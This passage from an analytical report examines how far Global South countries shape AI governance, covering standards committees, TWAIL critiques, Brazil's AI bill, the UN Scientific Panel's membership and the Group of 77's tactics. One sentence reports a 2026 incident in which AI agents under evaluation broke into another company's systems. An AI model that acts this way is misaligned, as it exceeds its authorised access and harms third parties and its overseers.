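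Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about what happens inside standards committees. Northern countries sent much larger delegations and spoke more, while southern members often abstained. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. A multinational can also place its staff on several national committees and so influence several votes.

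India has a large pool of engineers, but that is not enough to ensure participation in standards work. In 2024 minutes of the Bureau of Indian Standards, several experts who had offered to work on SC 42 documents are listed with the note "No further response". The minutes do not explain why, but standards work is usually unpaid, so the experts may have had other jobs to do.

Travel adds to the cost of participating. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* asks for sessions in places that African participants can reach. SC 42's parent committee met in São Paulo in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), which must have made attendance easier for Brazilians but for hardly anyone from Nairobi.

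China is again the exception. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) finds that, after decades of effort, China has become the most active participant in ISO and IEC. Money and persistence can evidently turn membership into influence, but few governments have as much of either.

Some of these standards involve moral choices, so it matters who takes part in setting them. Under an American rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. British delegates can point that out before a vote. If the rule also conflicts with equality law in Uganda, someone who knows Ugandan law and has read the draft has to be there to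 point it out.

### Third World Approaches to International Law

Some legal scholars doubt that more delegates would make much difference. They belong to Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of thought that young lawyers founded at Harvard in the late 1990s. TWAIL scholars argue that international law claims to be universal but developed partly as a way to rule colonies. Nineteenth-century European jurists reserved full legal rights for "civilised" states and so could treat conquest as lawful. When the colonies became independent, they gained formal equality but inherited rules they had not written.

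Natural resources are a standard example. In 1962 the UN General Assembly affirmed that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth. But capital-exporting countries signed investment treaties with newly independent states, and many of these treaties let a foreign company bring a claim before arbitrators if a change in the law damaged its business. A government still had the right to regulate its mines, but it might have to compensate foreign companies when it did.

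Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) argue in *TWAILing AI Governance* that African states have to adopt AI rules they lack the power to shape, much as colonies received legal codes from the imperial capital. They describe the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act as the product of "boardrooms in Brussels, Washington, and Beijing". Investment treaties and intellectual property rules then make it harder to regulate the foreign companies that collect data.

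They propose three remedies: recognition of data sovereignty as a principle of international law, closer cooperation on AI within Africa, and a legal approach that rejects the idea that technology is neutral. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) makes a similar critique easier to check by setting four tests for whether the AI economy is fair, including whether poorer countries have a say in setting standards.

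Effoduh and Mudeyi make an important point about investment treaties but overstate it when they write that the treaties prevent countries from passing laws such as data protection acts. Okolo and Raji counted about 38 African countries with data protection laws that included provisions on automated processing. A treaty can still make a government hesitate. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay over cigarette packaging in 2010 and lost, but the case took six years, and a poorer government might have withdrawn the law. Effoduh and Mudeyi cite no comparable claim over AI or data.

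They also say that African states are "forced" to adopt northern norms, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the OECD's principles without being members, and nothing suggests that anyone compelled them. TWAIL scholars could answer that a government with few lawyers will take whatever model is available. That is often true, but unlike a colony, such a government could choose a different model next time.

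### "Inclusive" governance and a southern agenda

By 2022, the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and others had all promised "inclusive" AI governance. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) argues that inviting southern participants usually leads to a "paradox of participation", in which they join the discussion but the same institutions still set the agenda and distribute the money.

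Png describes inclusive governance as seeking more contributors to an existing set of guidelines. The southern agenda addresses different problems: who owns the infrastructure, who mines the minerals and labels the data, and whether companies test unfinished systems on populations with little legal protection. Northern institutions could meet any target for southern delegates without discussing these problems.

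Png proposes three roles for southern actors:

1. They can challenge governance bodies that exclude them.
2. They can contribute expertise on what risks mean in particular places, including their history.
3. They can supply alternative ways to govern AI, such as cooperation between southern countries or shared control.

Governments can challenge an exclusionary body without much money, because objecting to a draft takes few staff. Local expertise is also in demand. For example, a laboratory needs someone who knows Tigrinya to tell it that its model has prescribed insecticide in that language. But if southern experts supply examples of local harm while northern experts decide what counts as a risk, the old division of labour continues, a danger that decolonial writers would recognise. Png tries to avoid this by including the interpretation of risks in the southern experts' role.

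Alternative forms of governance would change the most and are the hardest to achieve. Png admits that the "Souths" have different political systems and interests, which limits how far they can act together.

Okolo and Raji want countries of the Global Majority to help create the rules. They agree that inviting these countries to the sidelines or letting them sign a finished agreement is not enough. They are more hopeful than Effoduh and Mudeyi because they find that many southern governments and regional bodies are already writing their own rules, though this does not settle how original those rules are.

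### Did Brazil copy the EU's AI Act?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, and foreign governments may write similar laws. Okolo and Raji describe concerns that such laws don't suit the economies or enforcement capacity of poorer countries.

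The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter duties for the more dangerous ones. Okolo and Raji compare four bills from the Global South with the Act and show how far they follow it.

| Text | Categories of risk |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal |
| Chile, Bill 15869-19 | Unacceptable, high, limited, none |
| Mexico, bill of April 2024 | Unacceptable, high, low |
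| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Excessive, high |
| Nigeria, House Bill 942 | No categories, though developers must assess risks |

Chile's categories appear to be copied from the scheme, while Nigeria's bill takes almost nothing from it. Brazil's bill borrowed the central idea but changed much of the rest.

A commission of Brazilian jurists drafted Brazil's AI bill for the Senate in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and the Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. The EU did not impose the bill. It has leverage over other countries' privacy laws because it lets personal data flow freely to places whose protection it considers adequate, but the AI Act offers no similar benefit to countries that copy it. A Brazilian exporter must follow the European rules in Europe whatever Brazil's own law requires.

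Brazil's AI bill clearly borrows from the EU's AI Act. It bans some uses, puts heavier duties on high-risk ones, and requires developers to assess a system before putting it on the market. But the AI Act is mainly a product safety law with few rights for individuals, whereas the Brazilian bill gives people affected by a high-risk system the right to get an explanation, contest the system's decision and ask for human review. The Senate's version would also make developers pay for copyrighted works used in training, while in the EU they may generally use works lawfully available online unless the owner objects.

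"Adapted" is therefore the fairest description. Brazilian legislators could amend or reject what they borrowed, whereas Indians had no such power over the penal code that British officials imposed on them in 1860.

A TWAIL scholar could still object that Brazil borrowed the framing of the problem along with part of the solution. A law based on risk categories sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are and leaves aside who owns the systems. The objection has some force, although the payment for creators does address who profits.

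Borrowing also creates practical problems. The AI Act relies on European standards bodies to specify its duties in detail. These bodies are adopting some of SC 42's standards, but the EU found others inadequate for the act. A country with a similar law must write its own standards, use SC 42's or follow Europe's, which are set by committees on which it has no vote. The EU may also change the act after other countries have copied it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, which would have left countries that had copied the original timetable imposing those duties earlier than the EU.

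### The case for small clubs

A reasonable argument for leaving most countries out is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between a few governments could cover almost all frontier development. Small groups also tend to work faster. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

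Expertise is another argument for having a small group of countries write the rules. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* finds that most members of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, know less about AI than the safety institutes do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view that the institutes could write standards more quickly, though other countries might consider them less legitimate. Rules written by a small group can also spread later. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, but every country eventually joined.

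The record in AI is less encouraging. Rivalry between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. The US government sees no reason to bind its own industry, and the Chinese government will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) concludes that every major power chose innovation over accountability that year. Countries such as Kenya and Peru did not cause these problems. Excluding the other 191 countries saves very little time if the two that matter most for frontier AI cannot agree with each other.

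An agreement among only the countries that build frontier AI would suit some tasks. A limit on training the largest models needs the consent of the countries where developers train them, and a small club is probably the right place to negotiate it. But tracing an accident that involves several countries, or dealing with an open-weight model that anyone can download, requires cooperation from countries that build no frontier AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI likewise argues that governance has to span the globe to be effective. The history of the ozone treaty also supports this argument, since India and China stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that helped poorer ones replace the banned chemicals.

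Abungu and colleagues add that excluding Southern countries could anger voters in the North, many of whom have family in those countries. This seems optimistic, since the membership of an AI summit rarely decides an election.

Clubs are harder to defend on grounds of legitimacy, though this too depends on what they decide. If the United States and China agreed to restrain their own laboratories, Kenyans would have little reason to complain about not being consulted. Their complaint is much stronger when a club writes rules for others, or when a Kenyan company's ability to sell its product depends on a standard that Kenya's delegate could not afford to discuss. Giving every government a seat would not fully resolve that complaint, because a ministry may care more about foreign investment than about the people an AI system turns down for a loan.

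Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants for academics and southern participants, and better training for newcomers. Such grants are still rare, though they would cost very little compared with a data centre. They would also help Uganda use its vote in SC 42 more than another declaration in favour of inclusion would.

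## Representation in international expert bodies

Uganda can vote on AI standards, and since February 2026 a Ugandan, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, has also sat on the UN's Scientific Panel. She heads the AI centre at Makerere University in Kampala. She serves on the Panel in a personal capacity and does not speak for her government. Her influence depends on whether the Panel includes her questions in its reports and whether anyone has done the research needed to answer them.

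Geographic representation concerns where a body's members come from, while epistemic representation concerns whose questions, languages and evidence count in its work. A panel could have members from every continent and still write only about problems that researchers in California had already studied. Conversely, a few Europeans could write a good report on mobile-money fraud in Tanzania by relying on Tanzanian research, though no Tanzanian would have had a say in it.

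### Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. One is testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Suppose a nurse in northern Ethiopia tells a software company that its translation tool turns "antibiotic" into "insecticide". The engineers assume she has misunderstood the tool, although they would have investigated the same report from a nurse in Boston. If they ignored both nurses, they would be negligent, but they would not be committing testimonial injustice.

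Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because the shared concepts don't cover it. Fricker adds that the gap must come from their unequal part in making those concepts. Her main example is sexual harassment, which women suffered long before it had a name. An AI example is the Nairobi market trader whose cash business left no records for a bank's scoring system. If the bank's complaint form only lets her report an error in her data, she has nothing to write, because she was harmed by missing data and not by a wrong entry.

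Appointing an Ethiopian doctor to an expert panel could help reduce testimonial injustice if her colleagues believed her. Hermeneutical injustice is harder to correct this way, because a new member has to work with the categories that funders, databases and published studies already use.

### Three expert bodies

The UN High-level Advisory Body, the International AI Safety Report and the Scientific Panel have all tried to combine expertise with wide membership.

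| | High-level Advisory Body, 2023–24 | International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Scientific Panel, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | UN Secretary-General | Britain chose the chair, who recruited the writers; governments nominated advisers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Members | 39, from 33 countries, including five Africans and a Zimbabwean-born co-chair | About 100 experts; advisers from some 30 countries | 40, from 37 countries, including eight Africans |
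| Employers | Universities, governments, charities and companies, including Google and Microsoft | Mostly universities and research institutes | Mostly universities; four members work for US technology firms |
| Who holds the pen | The members, with UN staff | The chair and a writing team | The members, with three editors from the United Nations University |
| Who pays | Donor governments and a foundation | British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
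| US position | Joined the 2024 consensus that took up its proposal for a panel | Nominated an adviser in 2025; did not back the 2026 edition | Voted against |

Both UN bodies came close to gender parity. The Scientific Panel has 19 women and 21 men.

Southern governments have the weakest position in the International AI Safety Report. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition who could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. Southern experts on the Scientific Panel are authors. Yoshua Bengio leads both bodies, as chair of the safety report and co-chair of the Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

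No developing country appears among the Scientific Panel's donors. There is no sign that the donors influenced its findings, but a body that relies on voluntary funding from a few northern governments could struggle to take on work that doesn't interest them.

### How governments set up the Scientific Panel

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to have a light link to the Panel, through which they could guide its administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but his account does not flatter his own side, because government influence sounds worse than "independence".

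The northern position largely prevailed. The August 2025 resolution let the Secretary-General choose the candidates and required him only to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The Panel's findings do not need approval from governments or the UN. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies.

According to Oweke, governments were also unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. The office coordinates it anyway, with staff from two other agencies. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel would get its rules of procedure.

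Members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve unpaid for three years. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applications in English and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in five weeks, or about 65 for each place. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

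These conditions suit some applicants better than others. A professor on an American salary can afford unpaid work more easily than a consultant in Dakar. French-speaking Africa is represented despite the language rule, with one member each from Burkina Faso and Senegal, but one is a professor in Luxembourg and the other teaches at Princeton.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches:

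- The United States, which had asked for the vote, opposed the Panel as "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate cited sovereignty and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.
- Ukraine abstained, though it supported having a panel. It objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, because of his ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.
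- Paraguay voted against and Tunisia abstained. The summary gives no reason for either.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote. Two of the four dissenters, Paraguay and Tunisia, belong to that group, which had pressed hardest for the Global South to have a voice. The timing of the American objection is also odd, because the General Assembly had set up the Panel by consensus six months earlier. Two American professors serve on the Panel despite the objection.

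### Forty members, counted twice

The *Panel Members* page of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists each member's nationality and, for most members, an employer. Counting members by nationality gives a quite different geographic distribution from counting them by main place of work.

| UN regional group | By nationality | By place of work |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
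| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 22 |
| Hard to place | – | 3 |

Ressa is one of the three who are hard to classify, because she co-founded a news organisation in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York.

Twenty of the Panel's 40 members are nationals of Global South countries, if Singapore is counted as one. Only 11 of those 20 clearly work in the Global South, while six have posts in North America or Europe, including the members from Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Two members are US nationals, but at least seven work in the United States, which the limit of two members per nationality does not prevent. When ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, celebrated the contribution of European expertise, it included the Egyptian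 member, who works in Zurich.

A representation ratio divides a region's share of seats by its share of the world's population, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| | Africa | Europe, including Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 19% | 9% |
| Seats by nationality | 8 (20%) | 12 (30%) |
| Ratio by nationality | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Seats by place of work | 3 (7.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |
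| Ratio by place of work | 0.4 | 3.1 |

Africa has slightly more than its share of experts by nationality, but well under half its share by place of work. Europe has about three times its share by either measure. It loses some experts to American universities but gains others from Africa.

The ratio works better for regions than for countries. India has 18 per cent of the world's people and one member, which gives it a ratio of 0.14. Saint Kitts and Nevis also has one member but fewer than 50,000 people, so its ratio is in the thousands. Another possible standard is a region's share of UN member states. Africa has 28 per cent of them, and by that measure its eight seats are too few.

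Where someone works is only a rough guide to what they know. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a researcher at Princeton applies to American funders, and American colleagues judge the work. Over a career, this probably affects which questions researchers study more than their nationality does.

Four members work mainly for US technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. These firms have as many people on the Panel as Latin America and the Caribbean. Tadesse is Ethiopian and runs a laboratory in Kenya, so he counts towards Africa's total by both nationality and location.

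Oweke doubts that the Panel can avoid company influence with these members, and notes that critics have accused some of the firms of suppressing unfavourable research. However, members must disclose their interests, and the four cannot outvote the other 36. Companies also built 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, and their staff know things about those models that professors don't. That is a weaker reason to include company experts than it seems, since an outside body can question them without making them authors.

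### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report has 58 pages and 386 references, and covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. It leaves out military uses, as the General Assembly's resolution requires. The report represents a "broad consensus", and members do not have to agree with every point. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

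Some evidence on the Global South reached the report through members' own research, including work by a member from the North. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates is the first author of one cited study, on improving how language models handle African languages. Another, on how AI ranks the world's languages, is the source for the estimate that more than 1,000 languages are ready for AI systems that do not yet serve them. Anna Korhonen, the Panel's Finnish member, who works at Cambridge, is one of its co-authors.

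The Panel also used cases from clinics and farms. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and saved thousands from blindness because hospitals were ready to treat them. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an application that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. The Panel cites the mistranslated antibiotic from Ethiopia as a warning.

The Panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places, and that economists have mainly studied large firms and formal jobs. It warns that policy based on such studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The Panel can do little about this, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. A Nigerian member, for example, cannot add findings on how AI affects street traders in Lagos if nobody has studied the subject.

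Three months before the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's report, Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, asked the Panel to study AI's economic effects on developing countries, their access to AI and its benefits, and the fragmented state of AI governance. The report covers all three subjects. Danish also wanted the Panel to determine how much value companies extract from data from the Global South, but the report gives no figure for this. The Panel says it is unresolved who captures the gains from AI, and lists the global supply chain, including data labelling, among the gaps in the evidence.

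The Panel took some of its basic concepts from northern bodies. It cites the International AI Safety Report for its claim that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act on too little evidence or wait until it is too late. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the Panel's definition of AI to wording from the OECD and the EU, and objects that it leaves out the people who design and train the systems. That omission should especially trouble southern critics, since many of them want to discuss who owns the technology. The borrowing itself is less troubling, because ideas from northern bodies may be perfectly good.

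The Panel was also less careful in repeating the claim that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The claim favours the Global South's case, but the count behind it covered only seven initiatives outside the UN.

The Panel's shorter thematic briefs give a clearer idea of its priorities, and so far they have covered both loss of control and capacity-building. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief in September. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In November the Panel published a brief on capacity-building, which China had urged it to treat as a core issue. According to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the main finding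 is that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, for instance through systems built for a single task in health or farming. The brief also recommends tests written with native speakers.

### The climate panel's record

The obvious comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Hundreds of scientists write its assessments, and each cycle takes six or seven years. Governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries line by line. This is a much stronger link between governments and experts than developing countries asked for in AI.

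The share of IPCC authors from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 37 per cent in the fifth assessment to 44 per cent in the sixth and 51 per cent in the seventh, now under way. The Scientific Panel started with a similar proportion, though it has 40 members instead of several hundred. Such figures don't show where authors trained. Esteve Corbera and colleagues found in 2016 that many authors who worked on the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions had trained at British and American institutions, whatever their nationality.

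A dispute in 1995 helps explain why southern governments might want a link to an expert panel. Economists writing for the IPCC's second assessment valued a life lost in a poor country at a tenth or less of one lost in a rich country, because their method depended on what people could pay to avoid danger. The economists treated this as a technical matter, but when governments met to approve the summary, delegates from India and other developing countries objected that it was a moral one. The economists kept their figures, though the summary recorded that there was no consensus on how to value lives.

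The Scientific Panel has no meeting like the IPCC's, where governments approve the summary. If the Panel's economists someday estimate AI's harm by lost earnings, they will count a worker in Zurich for far more than one in Kampala, and no government will be able to hold up the summary. Northern governments nonetheless had good reason to worry about approval meetings. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters have used the IPCC's meetings to weaken statements about fossil fuels, and a government could do the same to findings about surveillance.

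### Is the expertise simply in the North?

One objection to regional balance is that most AI experts live in a few rich countries, so a panel chosen for knowledge will come from those countries. The count by place of work partly supports this, since several of the outstanding Africans the UN found were working in Europe and North America.

The objection is strongest for frontier models, which almost nobody outside the United States and China has built. But professors in Vienna or Montreal have not built such models either, and most people who have built them work for a few companies. Applying the objection consistently would fill the Panel with company staff, which almost no government wants.

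It is also only partly relevant to the Panel's job, which is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Someone who has worked with Ugandan farmers or built models for Southeast Asian languages, as the Singaporean member Leslie Teo has, knows things about impacts that a frontier developer does not, and people with that knowledge are often in the South.

Another objection is that regional balance lowers quality. A regional rule could never improve a panel if reviewers scored every applicant accurately and the panel's quality were just the sum of its members' scores, but neither condition holds. Reviewers rely on signs such as publications and prizes, which come more easily to people at rich universities. A panel's quality also depends on how its members' knowledge fits together, so a tenth specialist in machine learning adds less than the first person who knows how clinics in Rwanda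 work. With 65 applicants for each place, the UN probably did not have to lower its standards much, though checking this would require the reviewers' assessments of rejected candidates.

The preliminary report contains minor errors. Its summary gives 1945 as the year for a comparison of American jobs, while the main text gives 1940. The reference list includes the study of Tigrinya translation three times under different numbers. These errors seem to come from haste, and nothing links them to the authors' nationality.

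The IPCC's best-known mistake, a harder case, was the statement in its 2007 chapter on Asia that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. Asian scientists led the chapter, which might seem to support the objection, but an Indian geologist, V. K. Raina, disputed such claims in a 2009 paper for the Indian government, and the IPCC's chairman, also Indian, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". The IPCC withdrew the date two months later. A review by the world's science academies found that the chapter's authors had not dealt properly with reviewers' doubts about the date. The Scientific Panel has to publish every year, under a resolution that set no procedure for outside review, so a similar failure is a greater risk to it than its regional balance.

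## How developing countries use the United Nations to set the agenda

Northern governments got most of what they wanted in the design of the Scientific Panel, but developing countries hold a majority in the UN General Assembly, which created it. Their negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 and China, has about 134 members, a little over two thirds of the Assembly. The Assembly can set up UN bodies, choose what they discuss and approve the UN's budget. On almost everything else it can only make recommendations, which governments and companies are free to ignore. This limited what developing countries could achieve in the 1970s, when they used their majority to demand a different world economy.

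### The New International Economic Order

The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, after Arab exporters cut supplies to the United States and some of its allies. Many governments concluded that countries selling raw materials could at last bargain with the rich ones. Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, called for a special session of the General Assembly, and on 1 May 1974 the Assembly adopted without a vote a declaration on a New International Economic Order.

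The programme owed much to Prebisch, who had run the UN's trade and development conference in the 1960s. Developing countries wanted to link the prices of raw materials to the prices of the manufactured goods they imported. They also wanted to regulate foreign companies and get technology on easier terms. In December 1974 the Assembly adopted a charter on the economic rights and duties of states by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it, and France and Japan abstained, so the charter passed without the agreement of the countries that had most of the money and technology.

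Little came of it. Governments negotiated over a code of conduct on technology transfer until 1985 without agreeing on one, and abandoned a code for transnational companies in 1992. They did set up a fund to steady commodity prices, but with about $750 million instead of the $6 billion UN officials had proposed, and the agreement did not come into force until 1989. By then a debt crisis had driven many of the countries behind the new order to borrow from the International Monetary Fund on its terms.

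### What a majority can do without technology

The simplest tool is a joint statement. One delegate speaks for the whole Group of 77, so a mission with three diplomats doesn't have to cover every meeting. Iraq spoke for the Group in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026, while Kenya negotiated for it on AI. But a text acceptable to 134 governments tends to be general.

Governments can also sponsor resolutions. Whoever writes the first draft decides what the others have to argue about, and a long list of co-sponsors makes it awkward to object.

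Chairing a process gives similar influence. Under the rules of the Global Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary of the meeting. The choice of topics affects which ministers and experts come and what UN staff prepare.

If a majority of governments cannot get money for an idea, they can ask the Secretary-General for a report on it. UN officials then have to turn the idea into a proposal that other governments must at least discuss.

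Choosing the secretariat, the staff who prepare the meetings, is a less visible way to set the agenda. A telecommunications agency is likely to treat AI as infrastructure, while a human rights office would start from people's complaints. The Group made little use of this approach on AI. In March 2025 it was still discussing the choice internally, and governments eventually left the decision to the Secretary-General. UNESCO and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, led the joint secretariat for the first Dialogue.

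### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which members adopted without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, as Mills (2026) notes in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, and China was one of them. The title combines the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" with "for sustainable development", which developing countries usually ask for. Governments called for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life and for help in closing digital divides. The resolution is not binding, although Mills writes that it requires this protection of rights.

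China sponsored its own resolution on capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which reads like a complaint about American controls on chip exports. Developing countries could support both resolutions without choosing between the sponsors.

This rivalry gave developing countries some influence, because both powers wanted to be seen as their partner and competed for their votes. But neither sponsor attached any money, and the language about business did not help Malaysia when the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026.

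In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. They agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but not the global fund that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had just recommended to "put a floor under the AI divide". Instead, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's commitments.

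### What survived the negotiations of 2025

The Compact left the design of the Dialogue for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, which took eight months. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* timeline lists five readings of the first draft and three of the next.

At the opening meeting in January, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the results. In February the Group of 77 (2025) added that the Dialogue should lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. It also wanted the Scientific Panel to be able to commission new studies where evidence on developing countries was missing. Before the first draft appeared in March, the Group of 77 (2025) objected to holding the Dialogue in a different place each year, because this would make it harder for poorer countries to take part.

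The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting terms for the two bodies on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution met some of these requests.

| What the Group of 77 asked for in early 2025 | What governments adopted in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capacity-building as a purpose of the Dialogue | Yes, including skills in high-performance computing |
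| Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | A summary by the co-chairs, and consultations in 2027 on "common understandings" |
| Separate tracks for governments and for everyone else | One meeting for all, with a segment for governments |
| No rotation between locations | Rotation between Geneva and New York |
| New studies commissioned by the Panel | Synthesis of existing research only |
| Fellowships or training through the Panel | None |
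| Openness about funding | Donors' voluntary contributions made public |
| No high-level review of either body | The Assembly may decide on their future in its 2027–28 session |

Successive UN drafts under the same title show when the gains arrived. The draft of 4 June mentioned capacity only as "capacity gaps". The draft of 24 June expanded this topic to cover access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and added open-source software, open data and open models as a topic. In a new paragraph, governments also decided that the Panel and Dialogue "shall contribute" to capacity-building along with UN agencies. By the draft of 17 July, governments merely stressed this contribution and encouraged the agencies to help, and that wording survived almost unchanged.

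The Dialogue's expected result was harder to settle. In early June the plan was for a chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review. Three weeks later it was for a separate General Assembly resolution, and in July for a declaration for governments to negotiate. By August only consultations on "common understandings" were left. Common understandings are still more than a co-chairs' summary, because governments have to agree on them.

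The Group of 77 probably won the longer text on capacity, though the drafts don't identify who proposed each change. When the resolution passed, the Group of 77 (2025) called capacity-building its first priority and said it had shown "considerable flexibility" on the rest. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, was pleased that the Panel would be independent and that the Dialogue would include companies and civil society, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Each side got what it cared about most, but the EU's gains concerned how the bodies work and took effect at once, while the gains on capacity depend on agencies finding money for them.

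Governments also asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". The General Assembly decides the UN's budget by a two-thirds majority, so the Group of 77 could in theory have insisted on more funding. In practice, members have approved budgets by consensus for decades, partly because the biggest contributors could refuse to pay. So even inside the UN, a voting majority gives developing countries only limited power over money.

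### The Dialogue in Geneva

The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, came from El Salvador and Estonia. Their own summary, the best source on attendance, gives 163 countries. It also lists over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, as CADE reports. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries.

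The co-chairs had grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes, combining capacity and open-source AI under "Bridging AI divides". In April the Group of 77 (2026) accepted this arrangement but wanted more on financing, and noted that the plan did not mention the proposed Global Fund on AI. It also asked to discuss data centres' energy and water use, AI's effect on jobs, and "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions imposed by one country.

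Many of its other requests were practical. It asked that sessions not overlap, because small delegations can't attend two at once. It also asked whether there would be interpreters and what had happened to the resolution's travel support, which depends on voluntary donations. The group has two thirds of the Assembly's votes, but these requests indicate that its members have difficulty staffing, following and travelling to meetings.

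### The Group of 77's programme

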